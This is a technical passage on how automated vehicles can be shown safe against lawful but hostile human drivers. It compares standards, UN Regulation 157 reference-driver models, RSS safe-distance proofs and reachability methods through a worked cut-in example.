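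Manufacturers can derive limits from traffic data, as Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) did using the standard's method. Data may not settle the values, however. IEEE's companion paper, *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), lists maximum pedestrian speeds from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running. Data also cannot show how often people will make a movement that nobody has yet made, and such a movement could quickly become more frequent once a video of it spreads.

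The European Commission's type-approval rules require manufacturers to back their assumptions with evidence, but the values they use for critical scenarios should not be limited to those in existing databases. The Commission also sets some limits itself. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h on urban or rural roads must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s).

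The Commission's limits don't specifically cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard, as in the example. The automated car must avoid a vehicle ahead that brakes fully, "provided that there was no cut-in by another vehicle". A separate rule covers cut-ins, but it bases its limits on time to collision, which doesn't account for any later braking. Manufacturers must generate further scenarios for other foreseeable critical situations, and a careful manufacturer would include this combination.

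IEEE 2846 has similar gaps. None of the seven situations in the 2022 overview is a close cut-in, although the overview presents them as building blocks for more complex ones. An amendment completed in 2025 adds more scenarios and types of road user. A separate guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose and validate the values. IEEE's working group on behavioural safety states that IEEE 2846 excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

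### Whether a malicious but lawful driver falls between the standards

Several other standards could apply to a hostile driver, but each was written for a different problem.

| Standard | Subject | A driver who cuts in lawfully to cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in components | Outside, because nothing in the car has failed |
| ISO 21448 | Unsafe situations that arise without a fault | The cut-in is inside, but the motive plays no part |
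| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of the vehicle's electronics and software | Outside, because the driver does not interfere with them |
| UL 4600 | The safety case as a whole | Inside if the manufacturer or assessor raises it |

ISO 21448 comes closest to covering adversarial driving. Zhao and colleagues describe its aim as minimising both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Engineers who follow it would examine a dangerous cut-in whether the driver was malicious or careless. They could still underestimate the risk if they judged the cut-in by how often it occurs in normal traffic.

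Cybersecurity engineers consider attackers, but they look for attacks on the vehicle's systems. The Commission's approval rules, for instance, require protection from "unauthorised access" to the ADS.

The standards therefore cover the movements of a malicious but lawful driver, but not the driver as a deliberate adversary. A manufacturer could close this gap by taking the list of dangerous movements from its ISO 21448 analysis and asking of each one, as a security engineer would, who could cause it deliberately, how easily, and what they would gain. The results could go in the UL 4600 safety case, which has to cover the vehicle as a whole.

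### When a driver may trust others to obey the rules

Under the German legal principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), a driver who keeps to the rules can generally assume that others will too, unless there is a visible reason to doubt it. Without this principle, drivers would have to slow down at every green light in case someone ran the red. The principle is a manufacturer's strongest legal argument for using the lawful set.

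The German code limits this trust. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, so as to rule out any danger to them. A driver with priority must yield if the traffic situation requires it. Another driver may rely on this only after the two have reached an understanding, which is difficult when one of them is a computer. The code's first rule also requires everyone to be constantly cautious. Together, these rules amount to a duty to drive defensively.

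Article 17 of the Vienna Convention forbids drivers to brake abruptly without a safety reason, but Article 13 still requires the driver behind to leave enough room in case the vehicle in front suddenly stops. A following driver therefore cannot rely on the driver ahead to obey Article 17.

In the running example, just after the cut-in, the automated car is too close to stop in time if the other driver brakes as hard as possible, and it has had no chance to drop back. Until it restores a safe distance, it has to rely on the other driver not braking that hard. A manufacturer that makes this assumption should state it in the safety case, with evidence of how often drivers brake hard immediately after cutting in.

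That evidence could weaken the legal argument. The principle of trust suits an individual driver who knows nothing about the stranger ahead. The operator of a large fleet has records of thousands of cut-ins and may know that people in a particular district regularly cut in and brake. The British test for careless driving takes account of what the driver knew. If a court treated the operator's knowledge the same way, the operator would have a visible reason for doubt and could no longer assume that other drivers there would behave properly.

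## Choosing the standard: which collisions the vehicle must avoid

After setting assumed limits on other road users' movements, a manufacturer still has to decide which collisions its vehicle must avoid. Some movements within those limits make a crash unavoidable for any driver, and others leave just enough room for a driver with very quick reactions to avoid one. The standard in the safety case determines which of these crashes count as failures.

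### Four claims a safety case could make

For each movement *a* in the adversary set *A*, let *c(a)* be the probability that the tested vehicle crashes, *r(a)* the probability that the reference driver does, and *h(a)* the probability that an ordinary human driver does. *P(a)* is again the share of encounters in which the movement occurs. The last two columns apply each claim to the car that cuts in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s.

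| Claim | Condition | The other car holds its speed | The other car brakes at 6 m/s² at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions | *c(a)* = 0 for every *a* | Must avoid | Must avoid |
| No collisions that the vehicle causes | *c(a)* = 0 unless someone else is to blame | Must avoid, unless the cut-in was an offence | Depends on why the other driver braked |
| None that a competent and careful driver would avoid | *c(a)* = 0 wherever *r(a)* = 0 | Must avoid | May crash |
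| Fewer than human drivers overall | Σ *P(a)* · *c(a)* < Σ *P(a)* · *h(a)* | May crash if this is rare | May crash if this is rare |

A manufacturer can claim that its vehicle will have no collisions only by removing from *A* every movement that would make a collision unavoidable. Even then, an inattentive driver can run into the back of a vehicle that has stopped correctly. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for Great Britain, describes zero collisions as unrealistic.

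The claim that the vehicle causes no collisions needs a rule for assigning blame, such as the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). When the other driver acts lawfully, there may be nobody to blame. For example, a driver may cut in and then lawfully brake right away because of traffic ahead. Under Maierhofer and colleagues' version of the German rules, the automated car has 3 seconds to restore a safe distance, but it may crash well before that without either vehicle having broken a precise rule.

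Comparing the vehicle with a competent and careful driver avoids the question of blame. The comparison also does not depend on how often a movement occurs, so a hostile driver cannot undermine the safety claim by repeating one. But this standard allows the vehicle to crash wherever the reference driver would, and a hostile driver can look for movements that cause such crashes.

Only the claim of fewer crashes overall depends on *P(a)*, so hostile drivers can make it false. It can also hide a lot of hostile behaviour. Over the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's comparison, hostile drivers could have caused about 840 more injury crashes before Waymo's cars reached the injury crash rate of human drivers.

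Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines these claims by requiring safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for better road safety overall. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had earlier consulted on three standards, which match every claim in the table except zero collisions. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about anything more specific.

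*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h, combines blame with comparison to a human driver. The system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and a collision counts as preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided it. The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as more risk than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The European Commission's definition for fully automated vehicles refers only to "a manually driven vehicle", which is closer to the claim of fewer crashes overall.

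### The Japanese reference driver

Regulation No. 157 offers two driver models as guidance. Japanese experts proposed the first, which only ever brakes and never steers. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. Cars normally wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of their lane. The modelled driver starts to judge the risk once the centre of the other car has moved further than that.
2. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds. The driver considers the situation dangerous only if the time to collision is at most 2 seconds.
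3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g*, or about 7.6 m/s², on a dry road.

The cut-in in the example has a time to collision of exactly 2 seconds, so the modelled driver reacts. If the other car holds 20 m/s, the reference driver closes on it as follows:

| Phase | Calculation | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging and delay | 5 m/s × 1.15 s | 5.75 m |
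| Braking builds up | 5 × 0.6 − 12.65 × 0.6³ / 6 | 2.54 m |
| Full braking | 2.72² / (2 × 7.59) | 0.49 m |
| Total | | 8.78 m |

The 12.65 m/s³ in the second row is the rate at which the braking increases, and 2.72 m/s is the closing speed left when the braking reaches full strength. The reference driver therefore needs about 8.8 m and avoids the crash with 1.2 m to spare. If an automated car crashed here, the collision would be attributable, meaning that the reference driver would have avoided it in the same encounter.

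That verdict is sensitive to the assumptions. If the driver took a quarter of a second longer to react, 10 m would not be enough. If a wet road halved the braking, the driver would need about 10.5 m, so a hostile driver could make an attributable collision excusable by waiting for rain. The regulation allows assessors to add road friction and lighting to the scenario, and a fair comparison would require it.

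It also matters when the 10 m gap is measured. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide that drifts sideways at 1 m/s takes about half a second to get from the 0.375 m threshold to the lane marking. If the gap is 10 m when the car reaches the marking, it was about 12.4 m when the reference driver started to judge the risk. If the car moves sideways at 2 m/s, the reference driver has half as much warning.

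### When the other car also brakes

Suppose the other driver brakes at 6 m/s² from the moment the cut-in begins. Until the automated car responds, the gap in metres after *t* seconds is

gap = 10 − 5*t* − 3*t*²,

which reaches zero after 1.17 seconds. The reference driver starts braking after 1.15 seconds, so it hits the other car at a speed difference of about 12 m/s (43 km/h). A head start of half a second would not prevent the crash.

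The reference driver can handle either movement alone. It avoids a collision in the cut-in by 1.2 m. When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s², the reference driver needs a gap of about 25 m, which is half of a two-second following distance. The two movements combined require a gap of about 44 m, so tests that cover cut-ins and sudden braking separately would miss the crash.

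After the 10 m cut-in, the reference driver avoids a crash only if the other car decelerates at less than about 0.5 m/s², which is roughly what a driver can produce by lifting off the accelerator. An automated car with the quicker reactions and stronger brakes assumed earlier could avoid a crash at up to about 6.9 m/s². Between those two figures, a standard based on the reference driver excuses crashes that such a car could avoid.

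Regulation No. 157 partly closes this loophole. It requires an automated system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, including those a human driver could not prevent. A manufacturer should therefore treat the reference driver's performance as a minimum and, where its vehicle can do better, claim the better figure for those movements in the safety case.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

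The second model in the regulation is the Fuzzy Safety Model, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The model uses these values to set how hard to brake, whereas the Japanese driver model either does nothing or brakes fully.

The model first checks whether the other car is moving sideways into its path and could arrive before the two cars have passed each other. It then calculates two distances, in which *v* is the automated car's speed and *u* the other car's:

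safe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2,

unsafe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6) − *u*²/(2 × 7).

The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds. The modelled driver can brake comfortably at 4 m/s² or as hard as 6 m/s², while the other car might brake at up to 7 m/s². The final 2 is the gap in metres that should remain once both cars have stopped.

A proactive measure is 0 when the gap minus the 2 m is above the safe distance, and rises to 1 as that difference shrinks to the unsafe distance. The driver multiplies this measure by 4 m/s² to get the comfortable braking to apply. A separate critical measure estimates whether the cars will collide if the other car holds its speed. If it rises above 0, the driver brakes harder, at up to 6 m/s².

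In the example, the safe distance is 70.3 m and the unsafe distance is 42.3 m. The 10 m gap is far below both, so the proactive measure is 1. The critical measure is still 0, because braking comfortably would need only 6.9 m. The driver therefore starts braking comfortably after 0.75 seconds and avoids the other car with more than 2 m to spare. If the other car immediately brakes at 6 m/s², this driver crashes too, after about 1.2 seconds, because the gap was already too short for anticipation to prevent it.

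Gradual braking makes the most difference when a much slower car moves in further ahead. Suppose the other car enters 40 m ahead at 15 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. The Japanese driver waits until this falls to 2 seconds, when the gap is 20 m. If its delays of 0.4 and 0.75 seconds then run one after the other, it needs a gap of 21 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the other car at low speed. The Fuzzy Safety Model driver starts braking comfortably after 0.75 seconds and has about 18 m to spare.

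The Joint Research Centre's paper, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), compares the Fuzzy Safety Model with two models then in the regulation and with RSS. The other three models assume that the driver either does not react or brakes fully. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable situations, and the Fuzzy Safety Model classified real traffic data best. The researchers who designed the Fuzzy Safety Model also ran the comparison, so independent tests carry more weight.

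Regulation No. 157 does not specify which model to use, and the choice can determine whether a collision counts as preventable. If the other car moves in 8 m ahead at 20 m/s and holds its speed, the Japanese model's driver crashes and the Fuzzy Safety Model's driver does not. A manufacturer that chose whichever model's driver crashed in each situation could excuse more crashes than it could with either model alone. An assessor could prevent this by requiring the manufacturer to choose one model before testing, or to count a collision as preventable if either driver would have avoided it.

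### The rule for cut-ins in the main text

The main text of Regulation No. 157 also contains a test for cut-ins that involves no simulated driver. If the automated car is closing on the other car at *w* m/s, it must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > *w*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for delay. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. The gap is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The gap would have been about 7.4 m at the start of those 0.72 seconds, so the rule is slightly stricter than the Japanese model in this case.

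Like the European Commission's rules, Regulation No. 157 sets no specific limit for a cut-in followed by braking. The system need not avoid every collision in such conditions. The regulation requires only that it does not switch itself off or change its control strategy unreasonably.

### The competent and careful driver in the 2026 UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 and its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, cover automated driving far beyond motorway lane keeping. According to UN News (2026), they require automated vehicles to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The Department for Transport quotes the draft UN regulation as requiring this "as a general concept". Regulation No. 185 was still at the final legal step in December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted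 unless more than a fifth of them do.

Government and industry experts have been drafting guidance on how to interpret "competent and careful driver". The version in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as a technology-neutral benchmark. Under this version, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess whether it behaves as such a driver should, or combine methods, and the guidance does not rank these approaches. Manufacturers that use data on human drivers should select and process it appropriately.

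This flexibility is sensible for a rule that covers taxis, trucks and private cars, since no single braking model would suit them all. But it lets a manufacturer choose the standard for its own vehicle. For a lawful adversary, the most important choice is whether the reference driver must face combinations of movements, such as the cut-in with braking, or only one movement at a time.

The draft global regulation also required that the ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that this absolute requirement was unachievable, given blocked sensors, other people's unpredictable behaviour and the physics of stopping. It wanted a standard based on unreasonable risk instead. It also objected that the comparison with a competent and careful driver has no measurable baseline,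 whereas American safety standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own vehicles.

The driver models show that regulators can define a measurable baseline for a few motorway situations. Doing the same for a busy junction would be much harder, because the reference driver would have to judge who goes first as well as when to brake. The Alliance's argument is reasonable there, but an unreasonable-risk standard also needs a comparison. Without a reference driver, that comparison would probably be the average crash record, which contains little information about adversarial road users.

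GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an SAE proposal that would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the vehicle during its real-world or confirmatory tests. If the ADS played a role, the manufacturer must show, before approval, how it has dealt with the causes. After deployment, collisions would go through the reporting system, taking account of the law of the country concerned. The "played a role" threshold could help with lawful adversaries because it is much lower than being to blame. A car that reacted late to a cut-in would have played a role even if a court blamed the other driver.

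Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop listing "collision" as an example of failing to meet the ADS requirements, on the grounds that the ADS does not cause every collision and that some are unavoidable, such as those with road users who appear suddenly. That is reasonable for accidents, but a hostile pedestrian can step out suddenly from behind a van on purpose. If manufacturers recorded such crashes as unavoidable, they might not notice that the same person or the same trick had caused several of them.

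The guidance was not final in December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN's working party on automated vehicles sent a revised draft to the main vehicle-standards forum for its November session, and adoption is possible in March 2027.

### Whether the standard is too low

In an earlier British government consultation, 56% of respondents supported requiring autonomous vehicles to match a careful and competent driver, and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard. The Department for Transport proposes to keep the standard. It argues that nobody has defined a higher one in measurable terms, and that adding British requirements to the international ones would delay vehicles likely to be safer than average drivers. In workshops it commissioned, people were more willing to accept the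 standard once they understood that it was above the average driver's.

One respondent to a later call for evidence warned that a higher standard could make human drivers more aggressive if the vehicles seemed too cautious. A manufacturer can reduce crashes after cut-ins by leaving larger gaps, but other drivers can exploit those gaps by cutting in more often. Quicker reactions and stronger braking don't have this drawback, because other drivers can't see them until the car has to use them. A higher standard for emergency responses would therefore be less likely to encourage hostile driving than one that makes the vehicle drive more cautiously.

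The Department's argument that nobody can measure a higher standard is weaker for braking than for driving in general. Regulators could shorten the reference driver's delay from 1.15 seconds to 0.5 seconds and keep the rest of the model. The reference driver would then need about 5.5 m in the example instead of 8.8 m. Regulators would need test data to determine whether every manufacturer's sensors could meet that figure in fog or heavy rain.

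### How well the models match real drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both of the regulation's driver models on 38 real near-crashes after cut-ins. The near-crashes were recorded by SHRP2, an American research programme that equipped volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors. The researchers simulated each one with each model in place of the human driver. They concluded that the models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them. They recommend testing the models on near-crashes from every type of situation the models are meant to cover, using several measures of safety, and adding a component that reflects how urgent the situation is.

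Urgency matters for lawful adversaries because both models assume a fixed reaction time. The driver in the Japanese model takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, whether the other car drifts across gently or swerves in and brakes. If real drivers react faster to an obvious emergency, the standard would allow some crashes that a careful person would avoid. If they react more slowly to a subtle one, the vehicle would fail for crashes that a careful person would also have had.

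Near-crashes are a useful test because the real driver avoided a collision each time, but they make human drivers look better than they are because the sample excludes cut-ins that ended in a crash. Volunteers in a driving study are also not necessarily competent and careful. If a regulator fitted a model to these recordings, the modelled driver could be better than most people at the situations in the sample and untested on others.

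Even an accurate model of emergency braking leaves out what careful drivers do beforehand. They may notice a gap closing in the next lane and ease off before anyone moves sideways. Regulation No. 157 requires this kind of anticipation, for example towards vehicles that are cutting in, but the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the lack of any explicit assessment of it in its feedback on the draft EU rules. If the reference driver is already travelling at 25 m/s when the encounter begins, comparing the vehicle with it does not show whether the vehicle should have been going more slowly.

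### A driver who learns from provocation

Both models treat each encounter as the first. A person who has just had a car cut in and brake would be wary of that car, and might slow down, change lanes or let it go. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that drivers continuously adapt to traffic, perceived risk and interactions with others. It also describes BERTHA, a European project that has developed driver models intended to capture such differences in behaviour.

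In the example, suppose the other driver has already cut in and braked once, and the reference driver adapts by matching that car's speed of 20 m/s when it is alongside. If the car cuts in again with a 10 m gap, the reference driver can avoid a crash as long as the car brakes at less than about 4.2 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² without adapting. A standard based on a reference driver that doesn't adapt would therefore excuse a crash on the second cut-in that a careful person would have anticipated.

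Adapting lets a hostile driver succeed if their aim is to slow the automated car down. People also adapt in different ways, and some get angry and close the gap. Regulators would have to decide which of these reactions counts as competent and careful, and how long the driver should stay wary.

A manufacturer could still include a simple form of memory without waiting for a full model of human behaviour. It could test repeated encounters with the same car and require the vehicle to do at least as well in the second as a reference driver who had matched the other car's speed. The vehicle would need to recognise the other car only while both were on the same stretch of road. For provocations spread over days and different vehicles, the better comparison is with a local driver who knows, as a fleet operator should, where people often cut in and brake.

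## Proving safety against every permitted movement

The adversary set contains more movements than anyone could test one by one. A mathematical proof can cover them all by showing that no collision is possible while every road user stays within stated limits. Zhao and colleagues note that a software update often requires only a small change to a proof, whereas engineers would have to repeat their tests. However, they rate formal methods below simulation and road tests for realism, because proofs use a simplified model of traffic.

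### The safe distance in RSS

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the fact that no car in traffic can be safe against every physically possible movement by other road users. Human drivers cope by making reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave, and RSS expresses such assumptions as numbers.

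The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision:

*d* = *v* · *t* + *k* · *t*²/2 + (*v* + *k* · *t*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*).

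This is the safe distance from Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules, adjusted to allow for the car behind accelerating at up to *k* during its response time *t*. As before, *v* and *u* are the speeds of the car behind and the car ahead. The car behind brakes at *b* or harder, and the car ahead brakes at *c* at most. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop. This is enough because RSS assumes that the car ahead can brake harder than the car behind. After their speeds become equal, the car ahead is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

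In the running example, suppose the automated car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 12.75 m before braking, by which point it is travelling at 26 m/s, and needs another 56.3 m to stop. The total is 69.1 m. The safe distance behind a car travelling at 20 m/s depends on how hard the manufacturer assumes that car can brake:

| Assumed hardest braking of the car ahead | Its stopping distance | Safe distance | Impact speed if it actually brakes at 10 m/s² |
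|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 35.8 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 44.1 m | 7.7 m/s |
| 10 m/s² | 20.0 m | 49.1 m | No collision |

The last column assumes that the automated car keeps exactly the safe distance in its row and otherwise behaves as in the worst case. The formula is correct in every row, but a car whose manufacturer assumes 6 m/s² can be proved safe and still hit the car ahead at 45 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed, and that the car behind cannot know how good the other car's brakes are. A hostile driver in a car with strong brakes could take advantage of this.

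Assuming that the car ahead can brake harder makes the proof hold in more cases but requires larger gaps. If the assumed braking were infinite, the automated car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the safe distance in the example would be 69 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed values. The automated car would need another 11 m if worn tyres reduced its own braking from 6 to 5 m/s².

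### The proper response and the rule for blame

When the gap is smaller than the safe distance, RSS requires a "proper response" from both drivers. The car behind may accelerate only within the assumed limit during the response time. It must then brake at 6 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The car ahead must not brake harder than the assumed maximum.

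The proof uses induction to show that each safe moment leads to the next. If the gap is safe now, it must shrink to exactly the safe distance before a collision can happen. By definition, that distance gives the car behind enough room to avoid a collision if it responds properly. It brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies again.

The proof doesn't depend on the other driver's motive or on how often they brake. If the automated car is already at the safe distance, a driver who keeps braking suddenly to provoke a crash cannot cause one without braking harder than the assumed maximum.

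RSS defines a similar safe distance for sideways movement. During the response time, both cars may accelerate towards each other up to a limit, and then both must brake sideways. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and sideways, so the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was already behind the other, it has to brake. If the cars were already side by side, they must stop moving towards each other.

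Under Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, anyone who fails to make the proper response is responsible for the resulting collision. If the two drivers can see each other, every collision has at least one responsible driver, and if everyone responds properly, there are no collisions. *Vision Zero* (2019), also from Mobileye, extends RSS to driver-assistance systems, and its guarantees likewise hold when all road users comply.

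*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that RSS is safe and optimal for movement along the lane. The proof does not cover sideways movement. It also extends to compiled code, which engineers can use to check whether simulated cars conform to the model.

### What RSS requires after the 10 m cut-in

Before the cut-in, the two cars are too close along the road but in separate lanes, so the situation is not yet dangerous. It becomes dangerous when the other car moves across. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the proper response is to stop moving sideways, and the automated car already does this by driving straight along its lane. If the other driver keeps coming, they are responsible for any collision.

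This verdict conflicts with defining lawful behaviour by precise traffic rules alone, because the 10 m cut-in is lawful under those rules. A car could therefore comply fully with RSS and still crash in an encounter that its adversary set includes. An RSS proof supports the claim that the vehicle causes no collisions, but cannot on its own show that the vehicle avoids every collision a careful driver would avoid.

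Another RSS rule partly makes up for this by requiring a driver to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. The automated car has to look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the other car will keep its current acceleration. The manoeuvre must end in a situation that is no longer dangerous and must not conflict with the car's duties towards other road users.

If the other driver holds 20 m/s, the automated car can avoid contact by braking at 1.7 m/s² after its response time. Restoring the safe distance takes more braking. If the manufacturer assumes that others brake at up to 8 m/s², the automated car needs about 2 seconds from the cut-in to restore that distance, even if it brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it has responded, and it ends up travelling at about 16 m/s. Until the distance is restored, the proof does not cover hard braking by the other driver.

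If the other driver brakes immediately, the automated car can avoid a collision by braking at 6 m/s² only if the other car slows at about 3 m/s² or less. The Japanese reference driver in UN Regulation No. 157 can cope with only about 0.5 m/s². If the other car brakes harder than about 3 m/s² and there is no free lane to swerve into, the automated car cannot avoid a collision, and under RSS the other driver is responsible.

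### Keeping a fail-safe manoeuvre ready

RSS checks distances between pairs of cars. Online verification instead uses reachable sets, the positions each road user could occupy at each future moment under stated limits. While driving, the car calculates these sets for every road user around it and checks its own plan against them. According to Pek, earlier versions were too slow for cars that update their plans 20 times a second, and many of those versions had no alternative ready when a plan failed.

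Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, solved these problems in a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Each time the car makes a new plan, the method goes through these steps:

1. It predicts every position that other road users could lawfully reach over the next few seconds, allowing for measurement errors.
2. It finds states in which the car could stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a safe place or following another car at a safe distance.
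3. It looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts partway through the new plan, avoids all the predicted positions and ends in one of those states.
4. If it finds one in time, the car drives the first part of the new plan. Otherwise, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous round.

This proof also works by induction. The car starts in a safe state, such as parked, and begins a plan only if it has a safe way out of it. The proof doesn't depend on a reliable planner, so developers can change the planner, or use one based on machine learning, without a new proof. In 127 experiments on a closed track with a BMW 7-series, the safety layer kept the car safe even with a planner that randomly ignored obstacles.

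The method depends on what counts as lawful. Pek says guaranteeing safety is usually impossible if other road users may move in any way they like, and so restricts their movements using selected rules from the Vienna Convention and limits on speed and acceleration. The method assumes, for example, that drivers do not reverse in their lane or change into a lane for oncoming traffic, and that pedestrians cross the road roughly at right angles.

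One of these rules requires a driver who merges in front of the automated car to leave a safe distance. The prediction therefore excludes a cut-in that leaves a 10 m gap at 20 m/s, if the safe distance is close to the RSS figures. If a driver does this, the method stops assuming they will follow the rule and enlarges the set of positions it predicts for them. However, the car calculated its stored fail-safe manoeuvre under the old assumption, so that manoeuvre may no longer avoid a collision.

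In one of Pek's simulations, a slower car moved into the lane of an automated car travelling at 23 m/s. Braking alone could not prevent a crash, so the automated car swerved onto the shoulder. This would not have worked if an accomplice of the slower car's driver had been driving there.

The proof still holds if the model leaves out a traffic rule, but the set of predicted positions grows and the car drives more cautiously. Pek's method had no right-of-way rules, for example, so it allowed for drivers who turned across the automated car's path. A manufacturer can therefore cover lawful adversaries by leaving out any rule that a hostile driver could break without clearly breaking the law.

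### Driving as a pursuit game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats an encounter as a game in which one side tries to cause a collision and the other tries to avoid it. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) models the human driver as the pursuer and the automated car as the evader. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) explains that the aim is to determine whether the automated car can avoid a collision whatever strategy the other driver uses, including one that reacts to the automated car's actions.

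Let *x* be the state of the encounter, such as the positions and speeds of both cars, and let ℓ(*x*) measure how far they are from colliding, with a negative value for a collision. The value *V*(*x*) is the smallest ℓ that will occur if both sides play as well as possible. A computer works backwards from the end of the time considered, using

*V*(*x*) = min { ℓ(*x*), max over *m* of min over *n* of *V*(*x*′) },

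where *m* is the automated car's control, *n* is the other driver's and *x*′ is the state a moment later. The order of "max" and "min" gives the other driver the advantage of responding to the automated car's choice immediately. As the time steps become shorter, the formula turns into a partial differential equation named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs.

If *V*(*x*) is positive, the automated car can always avoid a collision from state *x*. The states where *V*(*x*) is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, from which the other driver can force a collision.

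For a single lane, the result can be worked out by hand. If the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² and the other car at up to 6, 8 or 10 m/s², the tube in the running example includes all gaps up to 18.8, 27.1 or 32.1 m, respectively. Each figure is 17 m shorter than the corresponding RSS safe distance because the basic game lets the automated car brake immediately, with no response time. Adding a 0.5-second delay, during which the automated car accelerates, gives the RSS figures.

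At the 10 m gap, an automated car that brakes immediately can avoid a collision if the other car slows at up to about 4.7 m/s². If the automated car takes half a second to respond, that limit falls to 3 m/s². Faster sensing and computing therefore help considerably when another car cuts in.

A car inside the tube will not necessarily crash, because the other driver may not make the worst movement. This matters in Germany, where the law has since 2021 required automated vehicles to have a system designed to avoid and reduce damage. Zhao and colleagues warn against a system that stops trying to avoid a collision and prepares for impact while the collision is still avoidable. A car that assumed a crash was unavoidable once it was inside the tube would make that mistake in the 10 m cut-in if the other driver held their speed.

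The game can permit less cautious driving than online verification with the same limits. *DualShield* (2026) explains that many methods based on forward reachable sets assume open-loop behaviour, in which road users do not react to each other. The game gives tighter guarantees because it accounts for the other driver's worst possible reactions as the encounter develops. The automated car can react too. If a pedestrian might step left or right, a single fail-safe manoeuvre has to avoid both paths, but in the game the car can wait to see which way the pedestrian goes before choosing a manoeuvre.

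Checking every permitted movement takes a lot of computing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that describing one other car with six quantities, each at only ten levels, produces a million possible states, and describing two cars produces a trillion. Engineers can reduce this computing by calculating the values in advance from the relative positions of two cars, as *DualShield* does, so that the car can look them up while driving.

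### What the proofs leave out

Each proof assumes more than limits on how other people drive.

| Problem | RSS | Online verification | Hamilton-Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor errors | Needs a separate statistical argument | Covered up to the stated measurement error | Not covered in the basic form |
| Hidden road users | Covered if they behave reasonably | Covered if the car assumes that someone may be just out of sight | Not covered in the basic form |
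| Several adversaries together | Covered if all of them keep to the limits | Covered if all of them act lawfully | Covered in principle, but hard to calculate |
| A trapped vehicle | Possible if others break the limits | Possible if others break the assumed rules | The calculation may find no safe state |

Small sensor errors can invalidate a proof. Suppose the automated car follows at the RSS safe distance, assuming the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but measures that car's speed as 21 m/s instead of 20 m/s. It will follow 2.6 m too closely and, in the worst case, hit the car ahead at 5.5 m/s.

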